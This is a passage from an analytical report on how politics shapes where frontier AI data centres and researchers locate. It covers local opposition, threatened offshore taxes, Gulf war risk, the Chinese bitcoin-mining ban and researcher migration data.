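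Developers that failed to win approval for a site mostly tried again nearby. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis in September 2025, shortly before a council vote it expected to lose. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, the next month and began looking for another in the same part of the state. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large project, and the developer went ahead with a plan to build outside the city limits.

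Commentators disagree about where developers will go. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, Jamison (2026) expects the 2026 elections to move investment between American states, leaving developers with worse locations and longer waits for electricity. In *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, Barnes (2026) suggests that technology companies may look to Latin America for more compliant governments. The early cases support Jamison's view, because a company refused in one American county can usually try another.

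That could change if the delays became national. In the Carnegie model, adding a year to the typical American project drops the United States from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is unlikely to become law, though they describe opposition to data centres as a genuine public movement.

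Residents have reasons to object to data centres that don't depend on their views about AI. A data centre creates few permanent jobs, and its neighbours may pay more for electricity while the customers who benefit are elsewhere. Councils usually hold public hearings and vote before they act, so most local restrictions are strict but not arbitrary. The exception is a moratorium imposed after a company has bought the land and spent money under the old rules.

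Companies can afford to settle many of these complaints. The model's American site would lose $110 million in value if its electricity costs rose by 25%, and $178 million if it were delayed by three months. A developer should therefore be willing to pay a good deal towards its neighbours' power bills for a quicker approval. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that Anthropic will cover the local electricity bill at new American sites funded by the Australian bank Macquarie and Singapore's GIC. Daly and Cooper report that other technology companies are promising to accept fewer subsidies and keep fewer secrets from host communities.

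### The threat to tax data centres abroad

While American communities were turning data centres away, President Trump threatened to tax companies that built them abroad. On 20 November 2026 he told reporters that American companies could build in other countries, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said the administration would not allow a proposed data centre in Finland to proceed. He gave no rate, date or means of enforcement, and said he had not yet told his officials.

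The president's stated reason was that China would otherwise take the data centres. He also wants the jobs in the United States. A better security argument is that chips abroad are easier for an enemy to reach and that a foreign government could restrict access to them in a crisis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a version of this argument, but conclude that the United States needs its allies' land, power and money because no democracy can build enough alone. They warn that tariffs on allies and capricious diplomacy would make this harder.

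The threat would apply to American companies in general, but it fails most of the tests of a predictable rule. It is also far from becoming a tax, which only Congress can create under the US constitution. Officials could more easily refuse export licences for the chips, because that needs no vote in Congress.

A tax would probably not bring many projects home. The United States already beats eight of the nine other countries in the Carnegie model before any tax. A company that builds in one of those eight usually has a reason the model leaves out, such as a customer whose data can't leave the country, or a shortage of American sites that could open in time. If the customer's data can't leave, a tax would raise the customer's price or hand the business to a foreign competitor. A company that went abroad for lack of American sites would bring its project home only if it could find the power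 in the United States. Otherwise the tax would reduce the total computing that American companies own.

The threat may still delay foreign projects. A company about to sign a lease abroad can expect to learn within months whether the tax is real, so it has a reason to wait. It faces delays from councils at home and from a president who may penalise it for going elsewhere. On the same occasion Trump told American communities to make data centres pay them but not to "shut them off". The day before, the Senate had voted for a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. If the House passes it, the bill would probably do more than a tax to keep data centres in the United States, since waiting for power is developers' largest cost in the model.

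### War and sabotage

The Gulf states were the fastest alternative to the United States for new construction until war reached their data centres in 2026. An Iranian drone struck an Amazon facility, and Iran's military publicly threatened other AI sites, including Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi campus that OpenAI and its partners are building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also report disruption at the Emirati ports that receive building materials.

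They modelled a short war and a prolonged one. The short war delays construction by six months, adds 10% to costs other than computing equipment, and brings a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. These changes take the UAE site from 3.5% above the American one to 1.7% below. In the prolonged war, a one-year delay, 20% higher costs and a 1% premium put it 7.8% below, in sixth place.

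Those premiums may be too low. The same researchers cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that were a yearly price, it would be five times the premium in their worse case. To break even, an insurer must charge the yearly chance of a loss multiplied by the share of the property lost, so a 5% premium corresponds roughly to the 5% hazard rate in the earlier examples, which would reduce the value of 20 years of income by about a quarter. However, quotes from the first weeks of a war are a poor guide to the next 20 years, and the price of insuring Gulf governments' debt had already fallen back by April.

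Courts and reputation restrain the other pressures but not war risk, because an enemy state is trying to cause a loss and doesn't care about future investment. The expected loss also grows with the size of the site, since one strike can destroy more. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as a way to inflict losses on a rival.

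Europe has a milder version of the problem. The C-Lion1 data cable between Finland and Germany was cut in November 2024, possibly by a ship's anchor, and a month later a tanker carrying Russian oil damaged several cables in the Gulf of Finland. Finland has other connections, so service continued. A cut cable would do little harm to a training run, which depends far more on links inside the building than on links to the outside, but it could seriously disrupt a site in Finland that served customers in Germany.

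### Why companies build abroad anyway

Google has run a data centre in a former paper mill in Hamina, on Finland's south coast, since 2011, cooling it with seawater. Google's €13 billion commitment to Finland is probably what Trump had in mind on 20 November. Finland's attractions are easy to explain without politics. Since long before 2026, it has issued permits in parallel and had large amounts of wind power and a cool climate that makes data centres more efficient.

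Finland also shows that a stable host can change its terms. For about a decade it taxed the electricity of large data centres at a reduced rate of about 0.05 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. In 2025 the government decided to move them to the general rate of 2.24 cents. For a 100-megawatt site running constantly, the change adds about €19 million a year in tax. An estimate scaled from the Carnegie model's figures for American electricity prices puts the resulting loss in the site's value at about $150 million, or 1.5%, which is less than the loss from a three-month delay.

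Finland's tax change was an example of Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because it raised the rate for owners who had built when it was low. But it applied to the whole industry and went through the ordinary process for tax law, so owners could calculate the cost in advance. The government could also reasonably object to households paying a higher rate than some of the richest companies in the world.

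Politics explains more of the Gulf projects. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists 5 gigawatts of announced sites in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, out of almost 24 gigawatts across six countries outside the United States, China and Europe. The Gulf governments supply money and can order state-owned utilities to put AI first. OpenAI also cited access to customers, saying that up to half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the Abu Dhabi site.

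The US government approved of the arrangement. In May 2025 the White House announced that the UAE would also finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends replacing such one-off deals with a common framework. The tax threatened in November 2026 shows why that might help, since nobody knows whether it would apply to a project that the same administration had encouraged eighteen months earlier.

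Anthropic's first Australian lease is the closest thing to a test of whether AI companies move data centres abroad for political reasons, because the company signed it about three months after the June export order. Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, confirmed the deal on 16 September, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026). The site is on farmland about 250 kilometres west of Brisbane, and the developer is Zerra DC, from Singapore. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, citing Reuters, reported a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts, mainly for inference.

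Reports give different sizes for the site because they measure different things. Constantin (2026), in *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*, gives a computing load of 1.44 gigawatts, nearly as much as all of Australia's operating data centres (1.6 gigawatts). Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026) adds a maximum power demand of 3.24 gigawatts. The larger figures probably include cooling and spare capacity. MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) calculates that the finished campus could use 47 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of just under 2 gigawatts.

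Flight from the United States is an unlikely explanation for the lease, although the timing looks suggestive. Anthropic had signed a cooperation agreement with the Australian government in the spring, before the June order, and was already exploring data centres and energy projects there, according to w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment*. It also continued to sign much larger computing contracts in the United States, including one worth $45 billion with the cloud company Nscale. A campus for inference suggests that Anthropic was looking for customers and power. It may also have wanted some capacity under another government, but the lease would make sense without that motive.

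The project then met political obstacles in its new location too. On 30 November Queensland's government told the local council to postpone its decision on the campus for 60 business days. Australia's federal government had given the project environmental clearance only six days earlier. Of the 627 submissions the council had received, 625 objected or asked for a delay. One objection came from QGC, a Shell-owned gas company that wanted protection for its operations.

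Queensland's reasons were fairly good. It had no rules written for data centres, which left any decision open to challenge in court, according to the law firm Gadens' *Data centre planning approvals in Queensland*. The state is now writing a framework that covers electricity, water and community support, and it may take the decision away from the council. But the government changed the procedure after the developer had applied and found a tenant. If the whole campus opened three months late, the Carnegie model's figures would imply a loss of up to $2.6 billion. The real loss should be much smaller, because Zerra plans to open the site in stages.

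Anthropic and the developer responded that they were confident of continuing to work with the state. But the property company Goodman dropped a A$1.2 billion data centre in Sydney in September after local opposition. In Britain, OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project in April 2026 and blamed energy costs and regulation. The energy complaint is credible, since industrial power costs about three times as much in Britain as in America. Neither Goodman nor OpenAI pulled back because a government had singled it out, and a company trying to escape Washington's attention would face many of the same local objections abroad.

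### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the best example of computing leaving a country because of politics. Miners run specialised machines that compete to solve puzzles, and the network pays the winners in new coins. A machine earns the same wherever it is, so miners look for cheap electricity. In September 2019 about three-quarters of the world's mining power was in China, much of it near coal plants in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia or dams in Sichuan.

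In March 2021 Inner Mongolia announced that it would close its cryptocurrency mines to meet an energy target. On 21 May a committee of China's cabinet promised a national crackdown, and on 18 June officials in Sichuan gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mines. The government was worried about financial speculation and wasted energy. It applied the ban to everyone, but gave miners almost no time and no realistic way to appeal.

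The network's total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July and recovered by the end of the year. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share from the internet addresses of miners in several large groups. The table also shows the shares other countries would have reached in August 2021 if China's machines had all switched off instead of some moving abroad.

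| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | August 2021, if no machine had moved | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46.0% | 0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 31.1% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 15.2% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 5.9% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 12.6% | 4.7% |

The US share of mining doubled between April and August mainly because the Chinese machines had stopped, which shrank the total. By January 2022 the whole network was slightly larger than before the ban and the US share was still above 37%, so the amount of mining in the United States had more than doubled. Some of the added machines had been moved from China and others were new. The table also shows that China's share had fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, as miners elsewhere expanded faster.

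The machines were easy to ship, but many sat in warehouses for months because hosts in North America had no spare power. Some miners fleeing the sudden government order quickly moved their machines to neighbouring Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power. Within months the country ran short of electricity and cut miners off in the winter. In January 2022 its government also shut down the internet during mass protests, which stopped all mining there for a time.

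Some miners never left China. The country's measured share went from zero in August to about 22% in September, far too fast for anyone to have rebuilt the mines. The Cambridge researchers concluded that many miners had probably kept working in secret and used foreign internet addresses to hide their location. The zero in the table is therefore wrong, and the foreign shares for August are probably too high. The mining data company Hashrate Index put China at about 14% of the world total in October 2025, four years after the ban.

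This migration was possible because bitcoin machines were worth far more than they cost to move, and the same is true of AI chips. A common bitcoin machine of 2021 weighed about 14 kilograms and used 3 kilowatts. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips weighs more than a tonne and uses about 120 kilowatts, but it sells for millions of dollars, so air freight would add little to its cost.

Finding a site for an AI training cluster is much harder than finding one for Bitcoin machines. Bitcoin machines work independently of one another, need very little data, and can stop whenever electricity runs short, so miners could spread them among small sites with spare power. A training cluster needs liquid cooling, fast connections between its chips and a steady power supply that may reach a gigawatt in one place. OpenAI's Texas site took thirteen months to switch on its first 147 megawatts, which was unusually fast.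 An AI company also needs an export licence to take its best chips out of the United States, and its customers' contracts may specify where their data stays. It could not easily operate in secret either, because satellites can see a site of that size and its cooling equipment, although smugglers do hide smaller numbers of chips.

The ban also made it illegal to stay, so it is good evidence of how fast computing can move when its owners have no choice, but much weaker evidence of how they respond to a moderate risk. Today's AI companies are most like the miners who built outside China before 2021, while mining there was still allowed. China lost its majority of the world's mining in those years without anyone having to move a machine. American AI computing could lose share in the same way, but other countries would first have to connect tens of gigawatts of power. At the speeds in the Carnegie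 model, most of them would need nearly three years to open even a 100-megawatt site.

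## Researchers, immigration rules and mobility

Researchers can move even faster than bitcoin machines, so they should show the effects of political risk sooner than data centres do. The best-known figure suggests that they already have. The AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year alone, though the data behind the headline are less dramatic.

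### What the 89% measures

The headline describes arrivals, but the chart beside it on Stanford HAI's website shows net flow (arrivals minus departures). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American net flow at 324.6 at its 2022 peak and 26.0 in 2025. If the two percentages describe the same series, net flow was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024.

The report calls these figures 12-month rolling averages but gives no unit. Every country's 2025 figure is a multiple of one-twelfth, so they are probably averages of twelve monthly head counts. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 researchers in the peak year and about 310 in 2025. Even the peak gain was under 2% of the country's 220,520 such researchers.

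Net migration can change far more than arrivals do. Suppose 500 people arrive each month and 264 leave, a gain of 236. If arrivals drop to 400 and departures rise to 374, the gain falls by 89% to 26, although arrivals have fallen by only 20%. The American case looks different, because Stanford HAI's policy chapter shows that departures fell along with arrivals, which is a slowdown rather than an exodus. The American net gain in 2025 was still larger than those of all the other countries in the data combined (26.0 against 15.8).

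The counts come from Zeki Data, a London company that identifies people by their research papers, datasets and models, and follows their careers through public profiles. It has found 658,000 of them outside China. Zeki assumes people still live in their last known country until their profiles are updated, so a researcher who moved from Bangalore to California in November 2025 but hasn't said so online still counts as living in Bangalore. This hides both recent arrivals and recent departures, which pushes the newest net figure towards zero. If profiles showed only half of the moves made in 2025, the true gain would be 52 a month, and the fall in the last year would be 60% instead of 80%.

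An earlier Zeki report gives some reason to expect revisions. In April 2025 the company described American arrivals and departures as "break even", according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*. A year later its data implied a net gain of about 130 people a month for 2024. The earlier report covered 800,000 people, so the difference may come from definitions, but late updates would have the same effect.

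Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, wrote that the decline was "accelerating 80%" in a year, which could be misread to mean that four-fifths of the fall came in 2025. The implied figures put about half of the fall since 2017, and about a third of the fall since the 2022 peak, in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the drop from the peak came before President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

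### Other measures of movement

The consulting firm BCG counts a much wider group, made up of graduates who list at least one AI skill, such as data science or computer vision, on a professional profile. Its *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) reports that 315,000 of them changed country in 2025, 12% fewer than in 2024, and that about 24% of those who moved went to the United States. It also finds that the US share rose among highly skilled workers in general but fell in AI. Arrivals of AI-skilled graduates in the United States must therefore have fallen by somewhat more than 12%, but still by far less than 80%.

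Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni (2026), in *Talent in, Talent out*, followed 1.6 million technical AI professionals up to September 2025 and found that, for the first time in years, more moved from the United States to Europe than the other way. The United States may still have gained talent overall, because it draws heavily on India. The study's data came from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles professional profiles. According to the Center for Global Development's *Global Talent Mobility in 2025*, the previous edition of BCG's study also used Revelio data. The two studies therefore share many of the same errors, and any agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used separate sources.

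Profile data cover China badly, so studies of Chinese-born scientists track named individuals instead. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers who had first degrees from China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

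Leading AI researchers have recently left the United States at a rate of about 2.3% a year. CSET's earlier study, *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, used data up to 2018 and found that nine in ten Chinese citizens with American AI doctorates stayed for at least five years, a loss of about 2.1% a year. The rate barely changed between the two periods, although the United States prosecuted Chinese-born scientists, restricted student visas and closed its borders in a pandemic.

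The figures for early-career researchers are much worse for the United States. Half of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The figures come from The Economist, which sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Among authors with a first degree from China, about a third were working there in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Among those who had also earned a graduate degree abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% to 28%.

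That rise seems to contradict the 87 out of 100 who stayed, but part of the difference may come from who still publishes. Chinese universities reward conference papers, while American companies increasingly keep their research secret. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 stayers, 41 now work for companies. If all 41 stopped publishing, the ten who returned to China would be 17% of those still publishing at conferences, although they are only 10% of the group. People with Chinese first degrees also remain a large share of top researchers at American institutions, at 27% in 2019, 38% in 2022 (according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*) and about 35% in 2025.

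The Hoover Institution (2026) studied 356 researchers credited on seven DeepSeek papers. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 53.5% had never held a position outside China, which is good evidence that China can train frontier researchers without American help. Among those who had worked in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China, and a longer stay in the United States did not make people less likely to return. These findings on return are weak evidence of how well the United States retains researchers, because the sample excludes anyone who chose to stay at a company like Google.

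| Source | Whom it counts | Main result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI (Zeki data) | 658,000 authors and inventors | US net gain down 80% in a year | China, and recent moves not yet on profiles |
| BCG | Graduates who list an AI skill | 12% fewer moves worldwide in 2025 | The difference between a frontier researcher and an ordinary engineer |
| Pal and colleagues | 1.6 million technical AI staff | More moves from the US to Europe than back | China's own workforce |
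| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese-origin authors in the US in 2019 | 87 still there in 2025 | Anyone who arrived, or decided not to, after 2019 |
| The Economist | Almost 4,000 conference authors | 68% of China-educated authors work in China | Company staff who do not publish |
| Hoover Institution | 356 DeepSeek authors | 53.5% of those traced never worked abroad | Researchers who chose an American employer |

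None of these datasets records why a person moved. The most consistent finding across them is that established researchers mostly stay while fewer new ones arrive. Student numbers show a similar pattern. In autumn 2025 the Institute of International Education found that new international enrolment at American colleges had fallen 17%, while the total number of international students, including graduates on work placements, had fallen only 1%.

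### How policy reaches a researcher

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers, and employers apply for it on their behalf. On Friday 19 September 2025, President Trump announced a $100,000 payment for new applications, to take effect that Sunday. Large employers told staff who were travelling to fly back at once, and the White House did not explain until Saturday that existing visa holders did not have to pay. The government complained that outsourcing companies used the visa to replace Americans with cheaper workers, which is a reason to raise the price but not to give less than two days' notice.

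The fee equals about 3% of three years' pay for a frontier researcher earning $1 million a year, but 48% for a university postdoctoral researcher on $70,000. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, expects start-ups, universities and research institutes to suffer most. A famous researcher can avoid the fee with an O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no annual limit.

The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities sued over the $100,000 fee. In December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld it, finding that Congress had given the president wide powers over who may enter the country, and the Chamber appealed. A group of states brought a separate case in Massachusetts. Under the proclamation, the fee would expire after twelve months unless the president extended it. Employers who wanted to hire from abroad in late 2025 therefore had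 a good reason to wait, since a court might strike down the fee or it might expire.

The odds of getting an H-1B matter as much as its price. Companies compete for 85,000 new visas a year in a lottery, and about 25% of entries won in the round for 2024 and 35% in the round for 2026. The government has since weighted the lottery by wage, and estimated that the best-paid applicants would have a 61% chance and the worst-paid 15%. The change helps frontier companies, and they can plan for it easily because the government published a proposed rule and invited comments before adopting it.

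Security screening is much harder to foresee. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing Chinese students' visas after 2018, and engineers who said customs officers had seized and searched their devices or those of people they knew. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt the government had racially profiled them. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but by August the president was saying 600,000 Chinese students were welcome.

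The concern behind the screening is real. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. But most people delayed by screening have stolen nothing, and they can't find out in advance what would clear them.

Research funding affects mobility more slowly, through the universities that train new researchers. The administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, and Congress made only a small cut. Students choosing a doctoral programme in 2025 had to decide before knowing the outcome. Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, describes an earlier case in which funding and immigration policy together influenced where researchers went. In the 1950s Japanese researchers did important early work on forecasting the weather by computer, but their government had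 little to spend on it and few jobs to offer. The United States had money and a generous immigration policy for scientists, and almost a dozen graduate students from one Tokyo group emigrated there.

Finally, a government can limit what foreign staff may work on. The June 2026 export order could stop Anthropic's foreign employees working on models they had helped build. Export law normally treats permanent residents like citizens. If officials had applied that definition, a Chinese researcher with a green card would have kept access and a Canadian on a work visa would have lost it. Many Chinese and Indian researchers wait years for a green card, and orders of this kind add the risk of losing access to their work during that wait.

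In its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their employees and contractors were foreign nationals and whether any could reach the models indirectly. The mobility figures above end in December 2025 at the latest, so they can't show whether foreign researchers resigned over the order or whether recruiters used it to hire any of them.

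A researcher who objects to politics at work may also change employers without changing countries. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese-born physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025 and said about 40% of his decision was due to Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation".

### Studies of cause and effect

In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2024) used two events to measure what happens when skilled visas suddenly become scarcer. In 2004 the yearly limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which did more harm to companies that relied on the visa than to those that didn't. In 2007 and 2008 so many companies applied that the government allocated visas by lottery, so chance decided which of them lost workers.

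In both comparisons, American multinationals that lost out on visas under a limit meant to protect American jobs hired more people at their foreign offices, mainly in Canada, India and China. They added about 0.4 jobs abroad for each visa refused, and the most international companies added about 0.9.

The result is strong because of the lottery, but it concerns ordinary skilled staff at large companies nearly 20 years ago. A frontier developer could easily move work abroad too, since Google DeepMind is already based in London and both OpenAI and Anthropic have research staff in Zurich. But it might be reluctant to, because a small team building one model gains a lot from working in one place and from security rules that apply to one building. The visa limits were strict but not arbitrary, so Glennon's estimate also can't show whether companies react more strongly to sudden orders.

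*The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) tracked the top 5% of American inventors by number of patents between 1977 and 2010. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the flow of these scientists towards the first state eventually grew by about 1.8%. There was no sign that the flows had begun to change before the taxes did, which makes it more likely that taxes were the cause. But moving between states requires no visa, and the estimate describes the yearly flow, which is a small part of the total number of scientists.

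*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) estimates how taxes affect where the top 1% of inventors live, using data from eight rich countries. If the share of their income that top inventors keep after tax in a country rises by 1%, the number of foreign top inventors living there rises by about 1%, and the number of domestic ones by only 0.03%. Cutting the top tax rate from 50% to 45% raises that share by 10%, so it would increase the number of foreign top inventors by about 10% and the number of domestic ones by only 0.3%.

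The gap between those two figures matters more for frontier AI than either figure alone. People who have already left their home country are far more willing to move again, and American AI depends heavily on them. Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes when their employer did more of its research there. For most staff at an American AI company, that country is the United States, which should keep them there despite a good deal of bad policy.

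The closest evidence on arbitrary treatment comes from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that looked for economic spies from 2018 to 2022. It prosecuted academics, often for failing to disclose links with China, and many of those cases collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) tracked scientists of Chinese descent through the addresses on their publications. It found that their departures from the United States rose by 75% after the programme began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

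The researchers also surveyed about 1,300 such scientists at American universities, and 61% had thought about leaving. A far smaller share left in any one year, so such surveys are a poor guide to how many people will go. The pandemic and a rapid rise in Chinese science spending occurred in the same period and could have raised departures even without any prosecutions.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compares ethnically Chinese students with others from 2016 to 2019, before the pandemic. The Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became only 4% less likely to stay after graduating. In both cases, more of them went to other English-speaking countries instead. The study covers science and engineering in general, but the pattern is the same in the AI data, with a large effect on people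 deciding whether to come and a small effect on people already there.

Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine is an extreme case. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2023) tracked tens of thousands of active Russian developers through the locations they listed on GitHub, a code-sharing website. By November 2022, nine months after the invasion, 11.1% listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of developers from similar countries in the region. Another 13.2% of the Russians had removed or hidden their location, versus 2.4% of the comparison group.

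If every developer who hid their location had emigrated, about a quarter of the developers would have left Russia. The true share is probably lower, since some had reasons to hide their location while staying in the country. Those who moved were more active and better connected than those who stayed, so a head count understates the loss to Russia.

Many of the developers who left Russia went to countries they could enter without a visa. Their arrival increased the number of developers by an estimated 42% in Armenia and 94% in Georgia. But most Russian developers were not observed leaving, even though the country faced sanctions and had begun drafting men for a war. An American researcher unhappy with an export order has a much weaker reason to leave and would have to give up a high salary.

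### Recruiting abroad, and holding on at home

Several governments saw American policy as an opportunity to recruit researchers and other skilled workers. The European Union announced €500 million for 2025 to 2027 for its Choose Europe programme, mostly to attract scientists. Britain set aside £54 million to bring in 60 to 80 leading researchers and their teams. In its 2025 budget, Canada promised C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers, and a faster immigration route for holders of American H-1B visas.

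These sums suit academics better than frontier AI staff. According to the New York Times, Meta agreed in 2025 to pay one young AI researcher about $250 million over four years, roughly three times Britain's fund. A government can't outbid such an employer, but it can issue a visa quickly and avoid interfering with the recipient afterwards. When Canada opened 10,000 work permits to H-1B holders in July 2023, applicants took all the places within two days. Some of them wanted the permit as a second option and never moved to Canada.

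People who want to leave the United States in protest at its immigration policy may find similar policies in other countries. In BCG's data for 2025, Canada fell from the top three destinations for highly skilled people to seventh, after its government had cut immigration. Provisional French figures show visas for salaried workers down 15.9% in a year, according to Pal and colleagues. In Zeki's data, Canada had a net loss of about seven AI researchers a month, while Britain, the largest gainer after the United States, had a net gain of about five.

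Researchers leaving large technology companies have founded well-funded laboratories in Europe. Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta, left in late 2025 to start AMI Labs in Paris, which raised about $1 billion. David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London and raised a similar sum. Neither case is clear evidence that researchers are leaving because of American policy, since LeCun had long argued that the industry was pursuing the wrong kind of model and Silver already worked in London. But both show that investors will now fund frontier-scale attempts outside the United States, which gives unhappy researchers an alternative.

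One researcher's arrival can matter a great deal in a small field. Yang describes how Sweden created a university chair after the Second World War for Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading meteorologist who had made a career in the United States. Rossby brought colleagues over as visitors and persuaded the air force to pay for computer time. In 1954 Sweden became the first country to produce real-time weather forecasts by computer.

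China's equivalent is Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went back. Yang founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023, after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model with downloadable weights in December 2026, about three months behind the best closed models by Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The loss of one researcher can therefore be significant even when 87% stay.

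China both recruits researchers and restricts them. The Economist reports that its Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing. In October 2025 the government also introduced a visa for young foreign scientists that requires no job offer.

China's restrictions on AI researchers' travel are less well documented. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained by American authorities. The next month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government has published no such rule.

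If the reports are accurate, the policy protects secrets in the short run but also gives Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to return, since they might lose their passports and be unable to leave again. The datasets above could not distinguish researchers who stay abroad for this reason from those who stay for the salary.

### Why the flow fell

Policy is only one possible reason for the fall in American arrivals, and the timing makes it less likely to be the main one. Net flow peaked in 2022 and had fallen by 60% by 2024, while the $100,000 fee could have affected only the last three months of 2025. Earlier policies, particularly the treatment of Chinese scientists, could have contributed, but Zeki's data exclude China and so miss those scientists' moves to and from it.

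Hiring cycles fit the dates better. Technology companies hired rapidly in 2021 and 2022 and then laid off staff. According to Quinn, the explanations in Zeki's own 2025 study include less hiring by big technology companies, cuts to federal science funding, and governments' efforts to build their own AI industries.

Stanford HAI describes American and Indian researcher flows as near mirror images, so much of the fall in America's net gain consists of Indian researchers who did not come or who went home. Indian professionals are the largest group of H-1B holders and need an employer to sponsor them, so a hiring freeze keeps them out as effectively as a visa rule. BCG found that India's arrivals came mainly from the United States, Britain, the Emirates and Canada, which suggests they were returning Indians rather than foreign recruits.

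More Chinese researchers now work in China, in large part because its universities and companies have become stronger. Nine of the ten universities that produced the most authors at NeurIPS in 2025 were Chinese. The share of China-educated authors working in China rose by about 35 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, with roughly 25 of those points coming before the end of 2022. A student in Beijing can now join a leading laboratory without moving. American suspicion may have sped up the change, as the 16% fall in doctoral enrolment indicates, but China's universities would have kept more of their graduates anyway.

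Higher pay abroad is the weakest explanation. Pal and colleagues put median pay for software professionals at $131,450 in the United States and about $12,000 in the Indian state of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru. Chinese companies can now compete on pay for individual top researchers, but no other country pays as many people as much as the United States does. If pay alone determined where researchers went, arrivals in the United States would have risen after 2022, when American AI salaries climbed fastest.

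The H-1B fee could eventually let analysts separate the effect of immigration policy from that of a hiring slowdown. The fee applies to people recruited from abroad but generally not to foreign graduates already in the United States who switch from a student visa, while a hiring freeze should hurt both groups. If hires from abroad fell much further than hires of these graduates from late 2025, the fee would be the likely cause, and the gap would measure its effect.

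## What stops a frontier company from leaving

A researcher can leave the United States by resigning and buying a plane ticket, but a company has to take assets that the government can hold back. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 post from an AI safety non-profit, argues that the president could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would.

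By the post's standard, a company has left the United States only if it has moved its chips, staff, money and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and can't run without. A company that moved its headquarters to Toronto but still ran its models in Amazon's American data centres would remain within Washington's reach.

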